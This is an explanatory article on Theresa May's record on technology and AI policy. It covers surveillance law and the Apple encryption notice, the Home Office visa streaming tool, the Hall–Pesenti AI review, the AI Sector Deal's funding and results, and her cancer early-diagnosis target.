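# Theresa May and her government's technology and AI policy

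## Who is Theresa May, and what was her record on technology before she became Prime Minister?

Theresa May is a British Conservative politician who was Prime Minister from 13 July 2016 to 24 July 2019. For the six years before that she ran the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, domestic security and immigration. As Prime Minister she made artificial intelligence one of her government's long-term economic priorities, although the government gave most of its attention to Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union.

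Before she entered Parliament, May worked at the Bank of England and then for the payments industry's trade body. She won the new seat of Maidenhead, west of London, in May 1997 and held it until 2024. While her party was in opposition, she spoke for it on education, transport, culture and pensions, among other subjects, and chaired it in 2002–03. David Cameron made her Home Secretary on 12 May 2010, in a coalition government with the smaller Liberal Democrats, and she held the post for longer than anyone had in over 60 years.

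In June 2016 the UK voted by 52% to 48% to leave the EU. Cameron resigned, and May replaced him unopposed as Conservative leader, though she had supported staying in. In March 2017 she triggered Article 50, the treaty clause that starts a two-year countdown to a member state's exit. She then called an early election to enlarge her majority, but in June 2017 the Conservatives fell from 330 seats to 317 and lost it. From then on she needed the votes of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party. The House of Commons rejected her withdrawal agreement with the EU three times between January and March 2019. She announced her resignation in May, and Boris Johnson succeeded her in July. Her government did most of its work on AI after losing its majority, when passing any contested law was risky.

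She sat as a backbencher, an MP without a government post, until the 2024 election. She has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, as Baroness May of Maidenhead since August 2024.

### Number 10 and the departments

A British Prime Minister has a small office in Downing Street, known as "Number 10", with some civil servants, her political advisers and a small policy unit. Departments, each under a secretary of state, hold the budgets, the staff and most of the legal powers. The Prime Minister directs them mainly by choosing and dismissing those ministers, chairing the cabinet and its committees, and creating or merging departments.

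Two departments mattered most for AI policy under May. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which she created in July 2016, took charge of the Industrial Strategy, her long-term plan to raise productivity. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) handled digital policy and added "Digital" to its name in 2017. Policies credited to May could therefore have been designed by ministers and officials in other departments. Her responsibility for Home Office legislation is much easier to establish because she was the secretary of state there.

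### From the 2012 draft to the 2016 Act

Her first data policies went in the opposite direction from her later ones. In 2010 she abolished the previous Labour government's identity cards and the database behind them, and she also changed the rules on keeping suspects' DNA.

In 2012 she proposed the draft Communications Data Bill. Communications data is the who, where, when and how of a message, but not its content. The bill would have made phone and internet companies keep this data for 12 months, covering web browsing, social media and online gaming, at an expected cost of £1.8 billion. Opponents nicknamed it the "snoopers' charter", which was later also used for its successor.

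A committee of MPs and peers strongly criticised the draft that December, mainly over clause 1, which let the Home Secretary order any provider to retain any kind of communications data. The Home Office defended the breadth as a way to "future-proof" the law. According to the UK Parliament's *Report on the Draft Communications Data Bill published* (2012), the committee rejected this argument, and its chair, Lord Blencathra, called the draft's breadth apparent "overkill". The members could find only three types of missing data that would help investigators: data matching internet addresses to particular users, data on which internet services a person had used, and data held by overseas providers. Hardman's *Communication problems* reported that Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader and Deputy Prime Minister, called for a redraft. In April 2013 he withdrew his support altogether, and the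 bill could not proceed without his party.

In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU directive on which Britain's data retention rules rested. Data protection law required companies to delete any records they did not need for business. In *Communications data and interception*, May warned MPs on 10 July that police could lose these records "overnight". The emergency Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act became law a week later. It also stated that British interception law applied to foreign companies serving people in the UK. May presented the Act as keeping the status quo, but said openly that she still wanted the 2012 powers and lacked only the coalition's agreement. The Act was due to expire at the end of 2016, so Parliament would have to return to the subject.

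By then the Conservatives had won a majority and no longer needed the Liberal Democrats. On 4 November 2015 May presented a replacement that covered nearly every form of electronic surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies. In her statement to MPs, *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*, she argued mainly that technology had eroded an ability the state already had. She said police could trace an abducted child if the suspects co-ordinated by mobile phone, but not if they used a messaging app. The Home Office's *Home Secretary introduces draft Investigatory Powers Bill* quotes her as wanting "no area of cyberspace which is a haven" for people planning harm. She returned to this theme with the internet companies as Prime Minister.

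The new plan covered less of the committee's 2012 list than its nickname suggests. Parliament had already dealt with matching addresses to users in a separate counter-terrorism law, as May reminded the UK Parliament's *Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill* in January 2016. The bill provided for records of which services people used, but May dropped the demand that overseas providers retain data under British rules.

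Labour, the main opposition party, was mostly friendly to the bill. Its spokesman Andy Burnham told the Commons that the bill was neither a snoopers' charter nor a plan for mass surveillance. Labour abstained at the first major vote in March 2016, and only 15 MPs voted against the bill. The party obtained an independent review of the bulk powers. The bill became law on 29 November 2016, by which time May was Prime Minister and Amber Rudd was Home Secretary.

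### What the Investigatory Powers Act allows

Most of the Investigatory Powers Act restates existing powers, some of which had not been set out publicly before. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Bill receives Royal Assent* (2016) describes only one power as new, which covers internet connection records. These are logs of the services a device has connected to, and the government can order companies to keep them for up to 12 months. They show that someone used a social media site, but not which pages they read or whom they wrote to.

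May compared the record to an itemised phone bill. Both leave out content, but the comparison makes the record sound more innocuous than it is. The Open Rights Group's *ORG policy update/2015-w45* (2015) reports that the Labour MP Keith Vaz pointed out that such a list could still hold significant personal information. A visit to a mental health site is revealing even without a page title. May answered that police could not request the records for that purpose. This limits how officials use the records, but the company still holds them.

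The bulk powers let the intelligence agencies gather communications or data about very large numbers of people and search for suspects afterwards. They also cover "bulk personal datasets", which the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* defines as collections of personal data in which most people are of no interest to the agencies and unlikely to become so. When she presented the original bill, May disclosed that successive governments had used a clause in a 1984 telecommunications law to give the agencies bulk communications data. She credited that power with helping MI5, the domestic security service, uncover a 2010 plot whose targets included the London Stock Exchange.

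"Equipment interference" is the Act's term for hacking into phones or computers to copy what is on them, which might otherwise be a crime. The agencies can also do it in bulk against targets abroad.

The most intrusive of these powers require two approvals under the Act, an arrangement May called the "double lock". A secretary of state must first decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency the minister can sign a warrant that starts at once, and the judge decides afterwards whether it may continue. This was May's compromise between three reviews that had disagreed: the parliamentary intelligence committee wanted ministers to authorise warrants, the terrorism law reviewer David Anderson wanted judges to do so, and a panel at the Royal United Services Institute,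 a defence think tank, wanted a mix of the two. The double lock does not cover the Act's most novel power, which lets police and other listed bodies look at internet connection records without a warrant.

### The courts, the amendments and Apple

The campaign group Liberty began a legal challenge in February 2017, arguing that the bulk powers exposed everyone to surveillance, suspected or not, with too little protection for journalists' sources and legal advice. In April 2018, the High Court found that the rules on official access to retained data breached EU law, and the government amended them (Liberty, *Legal challenge*). The High Court ruled for the government on the human rights claims on 29 July 2019, five days after May left office (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Liberty v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2023). The Court of Appeal (2023) held that the Act's safeguards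 were adequate in every respect but one, the sharing of material from bulk personal datasets with foreign authorities. It also sent a question about journalistic material that the agencies collect through bulk hacking back to the lower court (Liberty, 2023).

The judges left the law's basic structure in place, and later ministers added to it. A 2024 amending Act loosened the rules on bulk personal datasets, added a new ground for using internet connection records and strengthened the system of notices to technology companies. The Home Office justified the change to notices by citing the risk that multinationals would introduce technology that prevents lawful access to data.

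Section 253 of the Act allows the Home Secretary to give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the means of complying with warrants. These notices have since caused the Act's largest public dispute. In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. This optional feature stores the encryption keys for a customer's iCloud files only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even under a warrant. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the withdrawal followed such a notice and appears to have been Apple's way of complying.

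For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the case in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, describe how information about it gradually became public. British officials briefed newspapers, and in August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. Weeks later the *Financial Times* reported a new order. Apple's first claim lapsed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. A hearing in the first half of 2027 will consider whether the notice is lawful.

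May did not issue the notice, but in 2015 she promised MPs that her bill would not "ban encryption or do anything to undermine the security of people's data". Encryption remains legal, but the second part of that promise is difficult to defend now that British customers have lost a security feature that Apple offers elsewhere. In the statement Martin quotes, the government says the notice only requires Apple to remain able to help investigators, as it has been for years. May made a similar point in 2015, when she told MPs that the bill merely moved an existing duty into the main text of the law. Both descriptions may be right, but the duty was easy to meet while companies held the keys to their customers' data, and became much more demanding once they began designing systems in which they did not hold them.

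### The visa "streaming tool"

While Parliament was debating surveillance, the Home Office was also automating part of its own work with almost no public debate. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that the department's visa directorate had been rolling out a "streaming tool" since 2015. The visa centre in Croydon, south London, adopted it in the first quarter of that year, when May was Home Secretary, and Istanbul followed in August 2016, just after she had left. The tool was therefore a product of her department, but the dates do not show that she ordered it or knew how it worked, and Bolt attributes it to the directorate.

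The tool was simple, and few people would now call it AI. It used a series of yes/no questions to rate each application green, amber or red for risk. Staff updated the questions using data on past immigration abuses and feedback from the officers who decided cases. Officers still made every decision, but the rating affected how quickly they were expected to work. In Croydon, they were expected to make 75 decisions a day on green visit applications and 25 on red ones.

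Bolt's worry was that officers would look for evidence that fitted the colour and pass over evidence that did not. His figures for Croydon in January and February 2017 give some support to both sides of the later argument:

| Rating | Visit visa applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% |

Nearly half the red applicants got their visas, so a red rating did not mean automatic refusal. Among settlement applications, Croydon approved a higher share of reds (72%) than ambers (62.5%). Still, when inspectors disputed individual decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend them. The table doesn't show how much the ratings influenced officers, because nobody had them judge the same applications without the ratings. EIN, an immigration law information service, reported a later inspection in which Bolt was confident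 that officers weighed red cases individually. He was less sure about green cases, which Croydon was granting at a rate of 99.5%.

The tool's use of nationality led to its withdrawal. The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove applied for judicial review in June 2020, arguing that the tool was irrational and broke the Equality Act. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* alleges that the department kept a secret list of nationalities that automatically received a red rating. It also describes a feedback loop in which data from past biased decisions led to more bias.

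Before the case reached a hearing, the government's lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign", as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports. It stopped on 7 August. Foxglove called this the first successful judicial review of a government algorithm in the UK, though no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful. The Home Office replaced it the same year with what it called an "interim workflow routing solution", which was still sorting visit visa applications when inspectors examined it in 2022, according to EIN.

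## How did AI enter her government's programme, and who drove it?

AI entered May's programme through her industrial strategy, the government's plan for the economy. In a UK government brochure for an international audience, she called the strategy "one of my first actions as Prime Minister". In July 2016 she merged the business and energy departments into the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and gave it to Greg Clark, who ran it until she left office.

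An industrial strategy is a government's attempt to influence which industries grow and where. Conservatives had been wary of such strategies since Margaret Thatcher. The Reuters report *Britain seeks interventionist approach to drive post-Brexit industrial revival* (James, 2017) presented May's version as a challenge to her party's hands-off tradition.

The new department inherited very little AI policy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had opened an inquiry in March 2016 after the government failed to produce even a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. In its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), published that October, the committee noted that ministers had named robotics and autonomous systems one of Britain's "eight great technologies" in 2013. The MPs found no strategy for the field, and no sign of the leadership council that ministers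 had promised in March 2015. They asked for a standing commission to work out principles for AI, and complained that the government still had not published its Digital Strategy.

### From a list of technologies to a review

May first linked funding to AI on 21 November 2016, in a speech to the CBI, the main employers' organisation. She promised an extra £2 billion a year for research and development by 2020, and a new Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund to help turn British research into products. According to the UK government's *PM announces major research boost to make Britain the go-to place*, the fund might support "robotics and artificial intelligence", along with biotechnology, satellites and advanced materials.

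The green paper, a consultation document, followed on 23 January 2017. Its main offer to business was the "sector deal", in which an industry would organise itself behind a leader and agree what it needed, and the government would help with regulation, trade, skills or new institutions. The UK government's *PM unveils plans for a modern Industrial Strategy fit for Global Britain* names five people already working on early deals, in life sciences, low-emission vehicles, industrial digitalisation, nuclear power and the creative industries. None of these deals was for AI, which the announcement mentions only as a candidate for the Challenge Fund, alongside smart energy and 5G.

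Part of the case for doing more was that British firms were slow to adopt existing technology. ITPro's *Government's Industrial Strategy promises AI and robotics investment* quotes the green paper's admission that the UK used less robotics and automation than most of Western Europe.

AI's position changed within six weeks. DCMS published the Digital Strategy on 1 March 2017, about a year late, because ministers had held it back for the EU referendum. Karen Bradley was the Culture Secretary and Matt Hancock her digital minister. The strategy included an independent review of how to grow the AI industry. A week later Philip Hammond, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), presented his spring Budget, which made robotics and AI one of the first three areas to receive Challenge Fund money. UKspace's *Business Secretary announces Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund investments* reports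 that Clark confirmed the amounts in April. This early money went mostly to machines. A later UK government press release lists £86 million for robotics hubs, compared with £246 million for batteries.

### The Hall–Pesenti review

The government chose Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti to lead the review. Hall was a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who had spent much of her career on the web and digital libraries. Pesenti ran the technology division of BenevolentAI, a London company that used AI to look for new drugs.

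In *Dame Wendy Hall* (2018), an oral history interview by Archives of IT, Hall says the invitation came by phone, "totally out of the blue". On 1 March 2017, the day the Digital Strategy came out, she and Pesenti attended a briefing at Number 10. Their hosts wanted a draft by the end of April and a nearly finished report by mid-July, so that ministers could read it over the summer. A team of civil servants wrote the text while the two chairs steered. The government published it on 15 October.

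Hall also remembers her hosts saying that the review could become a sector deal if it went well. She did not know what a sector deal was. When she found out, she thought AI was an unusual candidate, because a sector is normally a single industry, such as transport or pharmaceuticals, while AI is more like infrastructure that all industries use.

Her account matters for judging the report because it means that Number 10 had a use for the review before the reviewers started writing. They were to produce the industry's side of a bargain with government. Hall acknowledged years later that the review "was all about economic growth and job creation" (Hall (2025), in *AI- how we got here*).

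The report made 18 recommendations. Several dealt with data, which AI developers need in large amounts but which other organisations, such as hospitals, often hold. Each exchange can require its own legal negotiation, so Hall and Pesenti proposed "data trusts", ready-made sets of terms under which the holder and the developer could share data safely. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) also proposes that publicly funded researchers publish their underlying data in machine-readable form. Another recommendation concerned text and data mining, in which software analyses large collections of documents. Hall and Pesenti thought that anyone entitled to read published research should normally be entitled to mine it.

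On skills, they wanted a master's programme paid for by industry, starting with 300 students, and at least 200 more PhD places a year. They also recommended conversion courses for people with degrees in other subjects and fellowships to attract researchers from abroad. An AI Council would bring industry, universities and government together to oversee the work.

Their most disputed proposal was to make the Alan Turing Institute the national institute for AI. A group of universities had founded it in 2015 to work on data science, and Hall admitted in 2018 that it was an "unproven start-up". Universities paid for much of it, so it struggled to show what it did that they could not do themselves. She and Pesenti chose it anyway because they thought it was the wrong time to create a separate AI institute and saw little sense in having two national bodies for such closely related subjects. Hall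 said it was too early to tell whether the decision was right.

The UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017) promoted the report by claiming that AI could "unlock £630 billion for the UK economy". That figure was a consultancy's projection for 2035, so it supported optimism about AI in general but didn't measure what the report's 18 recommendations would achieve.

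A year earlier, a committee of MPs had focused instead on bias, decisions that nobody could explain, and ways to check that a system behaved as intended. Hall and Pesenti came closest to these concerns when they suggested that the data protection regulator and the Turing Institute write guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. The review's limited coverage of the dangers of AI reflected its remit. The government took up data ethics separately, starting with a commission promised in the Conservatives' 2017 manifesto.

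### Was Davos the spark?

Hall says "part of the spark" for all this came from the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2017. She believes the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, gave the world leaders there his book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, and that they went home worried that America and China would get all the new jobs.

The dates count against Hall's account of how AI first got into the programme. The Davos meeting ended on 20 January 2017, and May launched the green paper three days later. Mining Weekly's *UK outlines 'modern industrial strategy' vision* gives its length as 132 pages, too long for a department to draft and clear over a weekend. May had also named AI in her CBI announcement two months earlier. Hall may also have confused the 2017 meeting with the 2016 one, when David Cameron was still Prime Minister. The fourth industrial revolution was the theme at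 Davos in 2016, and Schwab's book came out that January.

Officials and scientists were working on AI before May became prime minister. In February 2016 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, co-chaired a seminar on the legal and ethical issues raised by AI with Mark Sedwill, the most senior civil servant at the Home Office, which May then led. This doesn't show whether May herself was interested in the subject. The seminar led to the Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence*, published in November 2016 with a foreword by Hancock, who compared AI's potential to that of steam power in the 19th century. The MPs' inquiry ran during the same months, and UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the government's formal response to 16 January 2017, the day before Davos opened.

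A weaker version of Hall's theory could still be right. In late January AI was one technology on a list, and by 1 March it had its own review and the prospect of a sector deal. Conversations at Davos, where May spoke that year, are a reasonable guess at what raised its priority in those five weeks. A more ordinary explanation is also reasonable: the Digital Strategy may have finally been ready, and the government needed something new to announce.

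### The election and the white paper

May called a general election on 18 April 2017, less than two weeks before the first draft of the review was due. Nick Timothy, her joint chief of staff, was one of the manifesto's main authors. The manifesto kept the Industrial Strategy and set a target of raising national spending on research and development to 2.4% of GDP within ten years. Timothy resigned the day after the election, but the government kept the strategy.

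The policy came together in one week that November. May confirmed the 2.4% target, up from 1.7%. On 22 November Hammond put £75 million in the Budget for the review's main recommendations. Five days later Clark's department published the white paper, the government's settled plan. It named four "Grand Challenges", long-term themes that cut across industries and departments: AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility, and the ageing society. AI was also to get one of the first four sector deals, along with construction, life sciences and the car industry.

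Ministers treated AI as a technology for the whole economy to adopt when they made it a Grand Challenge, and as an industry with companies, investors and a shortage of staff in the sector deal they signed the following April. This partly answered Hall's doubt about whether AI was a sector at all.

### Who was responsible?

Clark has the strongest claim among the ministers to have driven the AI policy. He controlled the Industrial Strategy and most research funding, he wanted an AI deal when the review came out, and Hall says she worked with him to build her recommendations into the strategy. DCMS was responsible for the Digital Strategy, data protection and relations with technology companies. Bradley spoke for it publicly on the review, and Hancock, who had been promoting AI since 2016, replaced her as Culture Secretary in January 2018. The two departments shared the work because AI concerned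 both their areas of responsibility. The government said the review would inform policy in both, and Clark and Hancock both signed the sector deal.

Two other ministers associated with May's AI policy took up their roles in it after the decisions of 2017. Margot James was a junior minister at BEIS until January 2018, when she took over Hancock's digital job. Jeremy Wright became Culture Secretary that July. They carried out a plan that others had made. Wright praised its continuing "momentum" in the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*.

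Among May's advisers, Timothy did most to make industrial strategy part of her politics. He had worked for her at the Home Office, and he believed that Conservatives should use the state to help places that had done badly out of the free market. Giles Wilkes, a former *Financial Times* writer who had advised a Liberal Democrat business secretary in the coalition, worked on the strategy in Number 10. Both men's connection to AI in particular is less clear. Hall doesn't name the people who briefed her on 1 March, and they could have been advisers, civil servants or both.

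Hall's accounts differ on May's own role. In 2018 she said that "the Government" wanted a review, and did not mention May when describing how it began. By 2025 she was writing that "Theresa May and her government" had asked for it. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), she told MPs that she was asked "under Theresa May", which could mean that anyone in the government made the decision. The 2018 account deserves the most weight because it is the closest to the events and her memory of other details seems to have become less reliable since. She now describes the result as a billion-dollar government investment, but in 2018 she put the new public money at £300 million.

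The documents from the time also suggest that the departments drove the work on AI. In their foreword, Hall and Pesenti thank the Business and Culture Secretaries, Clark and Bradley. The press release quotes both ministers but not May.

However, the briefing took place in her own office, where departmental reviews do not usually start. She had also chosen to mention AI in public twice before the review existed. In her foreword to the white paper, she put "artificial intelligence and big data" first among the industries of the future (UK government's *Industrial Strategy White Paper*). There is no good evidence that the review was her own idea. Most likely, May created the economic plan and wanted new technologies in it, people around her and in the two departments saw AI as a good candidate, and she then backed it.

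### What Brexit did to the work

Brexit was ministers' main public argument for the Industrial Strategy. In his statement on the green paper, Clark said that leaving the EU "allows—and requires" Britain to take long-term economic decisions (Hansard, 2017). May's foreword began with the referendum. She launched the paper six days after announcing that Britain would leave the EU's single market, and businesses wanted to hear what would replace it.

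But Brexit explains why there was a plan better than it explains why AI had a place in it. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, and France and the EU followed in 2018, though none of them had a departure to prepare for. If the British government had won the referendum, it would probably still have produced some AI policy at about the same time, though perhaps with less money or a lower profile.

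Ministers also did not use Brexit to write different rules for AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes May as an advocate of a "soft Brexit" that would keep British regulation fairly close to the EU's. That fits her proposals of July 2018 better than her position in early 2017. The shift made little difference to AI, because her government planned no AI-specific law and adopted the EU's new data protection rules in 2018. It also had scientific support for waiting, since the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had argued in April 2017 that a general law on AI would be inappropriate, although some uses might need restricting (Ritchie et al., 2025).

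The delay to the Digital Strategy, and then the election in which May lost her majority, disrupted the government's timetable. Losing the majority affected the AI programme less than it would have affected most policies, because the programme consisted of spending, advisory bodies and voluntary agreements, and ministers could do nearly all of it without new powers from Parliament. That may be one reason it went ahead when so much else stalled.

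The AI policy still needed ministers who stayed long enough to carry it out. In July 2018, less than three months after Culture Secretary Matt Hancock signed the AI Sector Deal, Boris Johnson resigned as Foreign Secretary over May's Brexit plan. May replaced him with the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, and gave Hunt's old job to Hancock. Jeremy Wright succeeded Hancock, becoming the third Culture Secretary in two years.

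## What did the government fund and build, and did it deliver?

May's government put most of its AI policy into the AI Sector Deal, which Greg Clark and Matt Hancock announced on 26 April 2018 as a "£1 billion deal". Only about a third of that was new public money. Somewhat less than a third came from private investors and companies, and the rest was research funding already in the budget.

### Where the £1 billion came from

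The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* puts the package at up to £0.95 billion, with up to £603 million in newly allocated funding and up to £342 million from existing budgets. That total excludes a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles (self-driving cars and cars that exchange data).

The £603 million includes contributions from industry and universities as well as government spending. In the UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), ministers announced more than £300 million of new government money and almost £300 million of private investment. These add up to about £603 million, so this is almost certainly the same money.

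| Part of the package | Amount |
|---|---|
| New government money | Just over £300 million |
| New money from outside government | Almost £300 million |
| Existing budgets | Up to £342 million |
| Total | Up to £945 million |
| Connected and autonomous vehicles, outside the total | £250 million |

The £342 million probably came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of university research. It had allocated £300 million to data science and AI research and £42 million to the Alan Turing Institute, which add up to that amount. Researchers would probably have received this money without a deal.

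The private money was less certain. Chrysalix, a Vancouver venture capital firm, planned to open a European headquarters in the UK and invest 40% to 60% of a $250 million fund through it, or up to about £110 million. The deal did not require the money to go to British companies. Global Brain, a Japanese investor, promised British start-ups £35 million over five years, but this was for blockchain and robotics as well as AI. Ministers also listed Google's new London headquarters as a sign of confidence in British AI, although Google had announced the building in 2016.

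### What came of the commitments

The UK government published two progress reports, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), one year into the deal, and *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). The table compares these reports with the main promises.

| Commitment in April 2018 | May 2019 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 more PhD places a year, and 1,000 government-supported places at any one time by 2025 | 16 training centres announced, first 200 students about to start | Up to £100 million for 1,000 PhDs over five years |
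| Turing Fellowships, starting with 10 people | First mid-career fellows due in October | £46 million, no number of fellows |
| Industry-funded master's courses, starting with 200 students a year | First wave of funding announced | 18 organisations funding places or placements, no student total |
| Exceptional Talent visas doubled to 2,000 a year | No mention | No mention |
| Data trusts | Three pilots complete | The same three pilots |
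| £20 million GovTech Fund | No mention | No mention |
| Office for AI | Created | In operation |
| AI Council, first meeting by mid-2018 | Chair appointed, first meeting due by summer | Roadmap published in January 2021 |

The government is more likely to have kept its promise on doctoral places than any other. The new centres' 1,000 PhDs over five years matched the Hall–Pesenti review's request for 200 more students a year, but fell slightly short of the deal's target of 1,000 students at any one time. Their courses normally take four years, so an intake of 200 a year keeps about 800 people in training. Other publicly funded students may have made up the difference, but officials gave no total. In 2021 they still listed the centres, the fellowships and the master's places as "announced".

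The government did more than it had promised on conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. The deal committed industry only to help assess whether such courses would be useful, but by 2021 there was funding for up to 2,500 places, including up to 1,000 scholarships.

The government had already kept its promise to double the number of Exceptional Talent visas available when ministers signed the deal. The visas were also open to people in the arts, engineering and other sciences, and none of the extra ones were reserved for AI specialists. Boris Johnson's government replaced them in 2020 with the Global Talent visa, which has no cap.

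Data trusts only reached the pilot stage. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, explored using them to tackle the illegal wildlife trade, reduce food waste and improve public services in Greenwich, south-east London. It found strong demand for data trusts, but its work covered only the first steps, in which the parties decide what a trust is for and design it together. Two years later, officials still had only the pilots to report.

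The GovTech Fund was meant to pay technology companies to solve problems for public services. Neither progress report mentions the fund, so the reports provide no evidence of what it achieved. The omission does not mean that the money went unspent, because the fund did run competitions.

The largest sums went to research and health. The government spent £50 million on five centres in Coventry, Glasgow, Leeds, London and Oxford to apply AI to medical scans and tissue samples. It then promised up to £50 million more to expand them. It also announced up to £79 million for AI programmes in engineering, urban planning and healthcare.

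The government created the Office for AI, a joint unit of BEIS and DCMS, to carry out the deal and the AI Council to oversee it. The Council was due to meet in the second quarter of 2018 but still had not met a year later. Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, became its chair, Wendy Hall took charge of skills, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis advised the Office for AI. The Council's most influential work was its January 2021 roadmap, which called for a national AI strategy. The government published one that September.

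The Office for AI was also supposed to agree measures of success for each part of the deal, but neither progress report uses any. In 2019 officials pointed out that venture capital investment in British AI had risen almost sixfold in five years, but the deal had existed for only one of those years. The 2021 list includes agreements that Johnson's government made with other countries. The reports are good evidence of what the government set up, but only weak evidence of whether it helped the industry.

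### The cancer target

In a speech at the Jodrell Bank observatory in Cheshire on 21 May 2018, May set one "mission" for each Grand Challenge. The AI and data mission was to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of diseases such as cancer, diabetes, heart disease and dementia by 2030.

Her cancer target had a later deadline. Within 15 years, according to the extracts in Bournemouth University's *PM's speech*, doctors would diagnose at least 50,000 more people a year at a much earlier stage of lung, bowel, prostate or ovarian cancer. As a result, 22,000 fewer people a year would die within five years of diagnosis. She admitted that success could not be guaranteed.

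Under the plan, software would compare people's genes, habits and medical records with national data to pick out those likely to have early cancer. Their GP could then refer them to a specialist, perhaps before they had clear symptoms. The Guardian's *May to pledge millions to AI research assisting early cancer diagnosis* (2018) pointed out that the plan would give companies access to NHS data for profit, which was bound to be controversial.

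Harpal Kumar, the chief executive of Cancer Research UK, told the newspaper that the 22,000 figure was the expected result of halving late diagnosis of the four cancers over 15 years. Together with the 50,000 extra early diagnoses, it implies that catching one of these cancers early raises a patient's chance of surviving for five years by an average of 44 percentage points. That is plausible, since The Independent reported later that year that more than 90% of bowel cancer patients survive for five years after an early diagnosis, compared with fewer than 10% after a late one.

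However, this calculation estimates the benefit of halving late diagnosis by any method and does not assess whether AI could do it.

Counting deaths within five years of diagnosis can also exaggerate the benefit of earlier diagnosis. Suppose someone's cancer will kill them in 2030 whatever doctors do. If doctors find it in 2027, the patient dies within five years, but if they find it in 2024, the patient counts as a five-year survivor. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. Early treatment does save lives, but some of the 22,000 could be people who learned of their illness sooner but lived no longer. May's wording in the speech was accurate, but her office had been less precise the day before, when the UK government's *PM to set out ambitious plans to transform outcomes* (2018) promised "22,000 fewer people dying from cancer each year by 2033".

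### Two views of the speech

In *Blowing hot air on science*, a post on the BMJ's website, the journalist Nigel Hawkes thought the 22,000 figure sounded like "a wild guess" and that the goal was far beyond May's power to deliver. Kumar's explanation partly answers the first complaint, since the figure was calculated, although the calculation started from an assumption.

Hawkes's other complaint, which is harder to answer, was that the NHS had a miserable record on IT projects and had never settled how companies could use anonymised patient records. This was a political problem that a Prime Minister could have done something about. The Hall–Pesenti review had warned seven months earlier that companies faced "an unfathomable task" in getting health data, and May did not explain how she would make it easier. She also did not restore the post of life sciences minister, which she had abolished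 in 2016. Hawkes wrongly blamed the loss of £10 billion on care.data, a patient records scheme from David Cameron's time. The loss came from an earlier Labour programme.

The physicist Richard Jones was more favourable in *Theresa May on Science and Industrial Strategy*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He thought British governments often picked the right projects but funded them on far too small a scale, and that numerical targets made ministers think about scale. He was not neutral, since he had served on an independent commission that recommended putting health and social care at the centre of industrial strategy.

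But Jones also questioned who would buy the products that came out of the missions. The obvious answer was the NHS, but people had been urging the government to use its purchasing power this way for years, with little effect. He expected machine learning to help with diagnosis only if hospitals also changed how they worked. He and Hawkes therefore disagreed more about the value of setting a target than about the obstacles to meeting it.

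Jones also calculated that meeting May's 2.4% target for research spending by 2027 would take an extra £7 billion a year from government and £14 billion from business. The official statisticians later changed their method and raised their estimates of business research spending. The new estimates put the country above 2.4%, even though most of the extra spending Jones had calculated hadn't happened.

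### Early diagnosis since 2018

In October 2018 May added the broader target of catching three in four cancers early in England by 2028, up from one in two. The measures she announced with it were conventional. The NHS would lower the starting age for bowel cancer screening from 60 to 50, buy new scanners and open rapid diagnostic centres.

The share of cancers that doctors catch early (at stage 1 or 2, before the cancer has spread far) has barely changed. Cancer Research UK found in 2026 that it was about 55%, compared with 54% in 2013, according to Eastern Eye's *NHS cancer detection is stuck at 55 per cent*.

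BBC News' *Cancers getting diagnosed at earlier stage* reports a more encouraging figure from NHS England. Doctors caught 58.7% of cases of the 13 most common cancers early between September 2023 and August 2024, the highest share on record and 2.7 percentage points above the pre-pandemic level.

The difference is partly technical. England has a quick dataset, which records the stage of only 13 types of cancer, and a slower, more complete one that officials use for the final statistics. The National Disease Registration Service found that the quick one usually gives a figure one or two points higher, and advises against comparing the two directly (NDRS, 2026). The rise of 2.7 points may well be real, but comparing 58.7% with the older 54% would exaggerate it.

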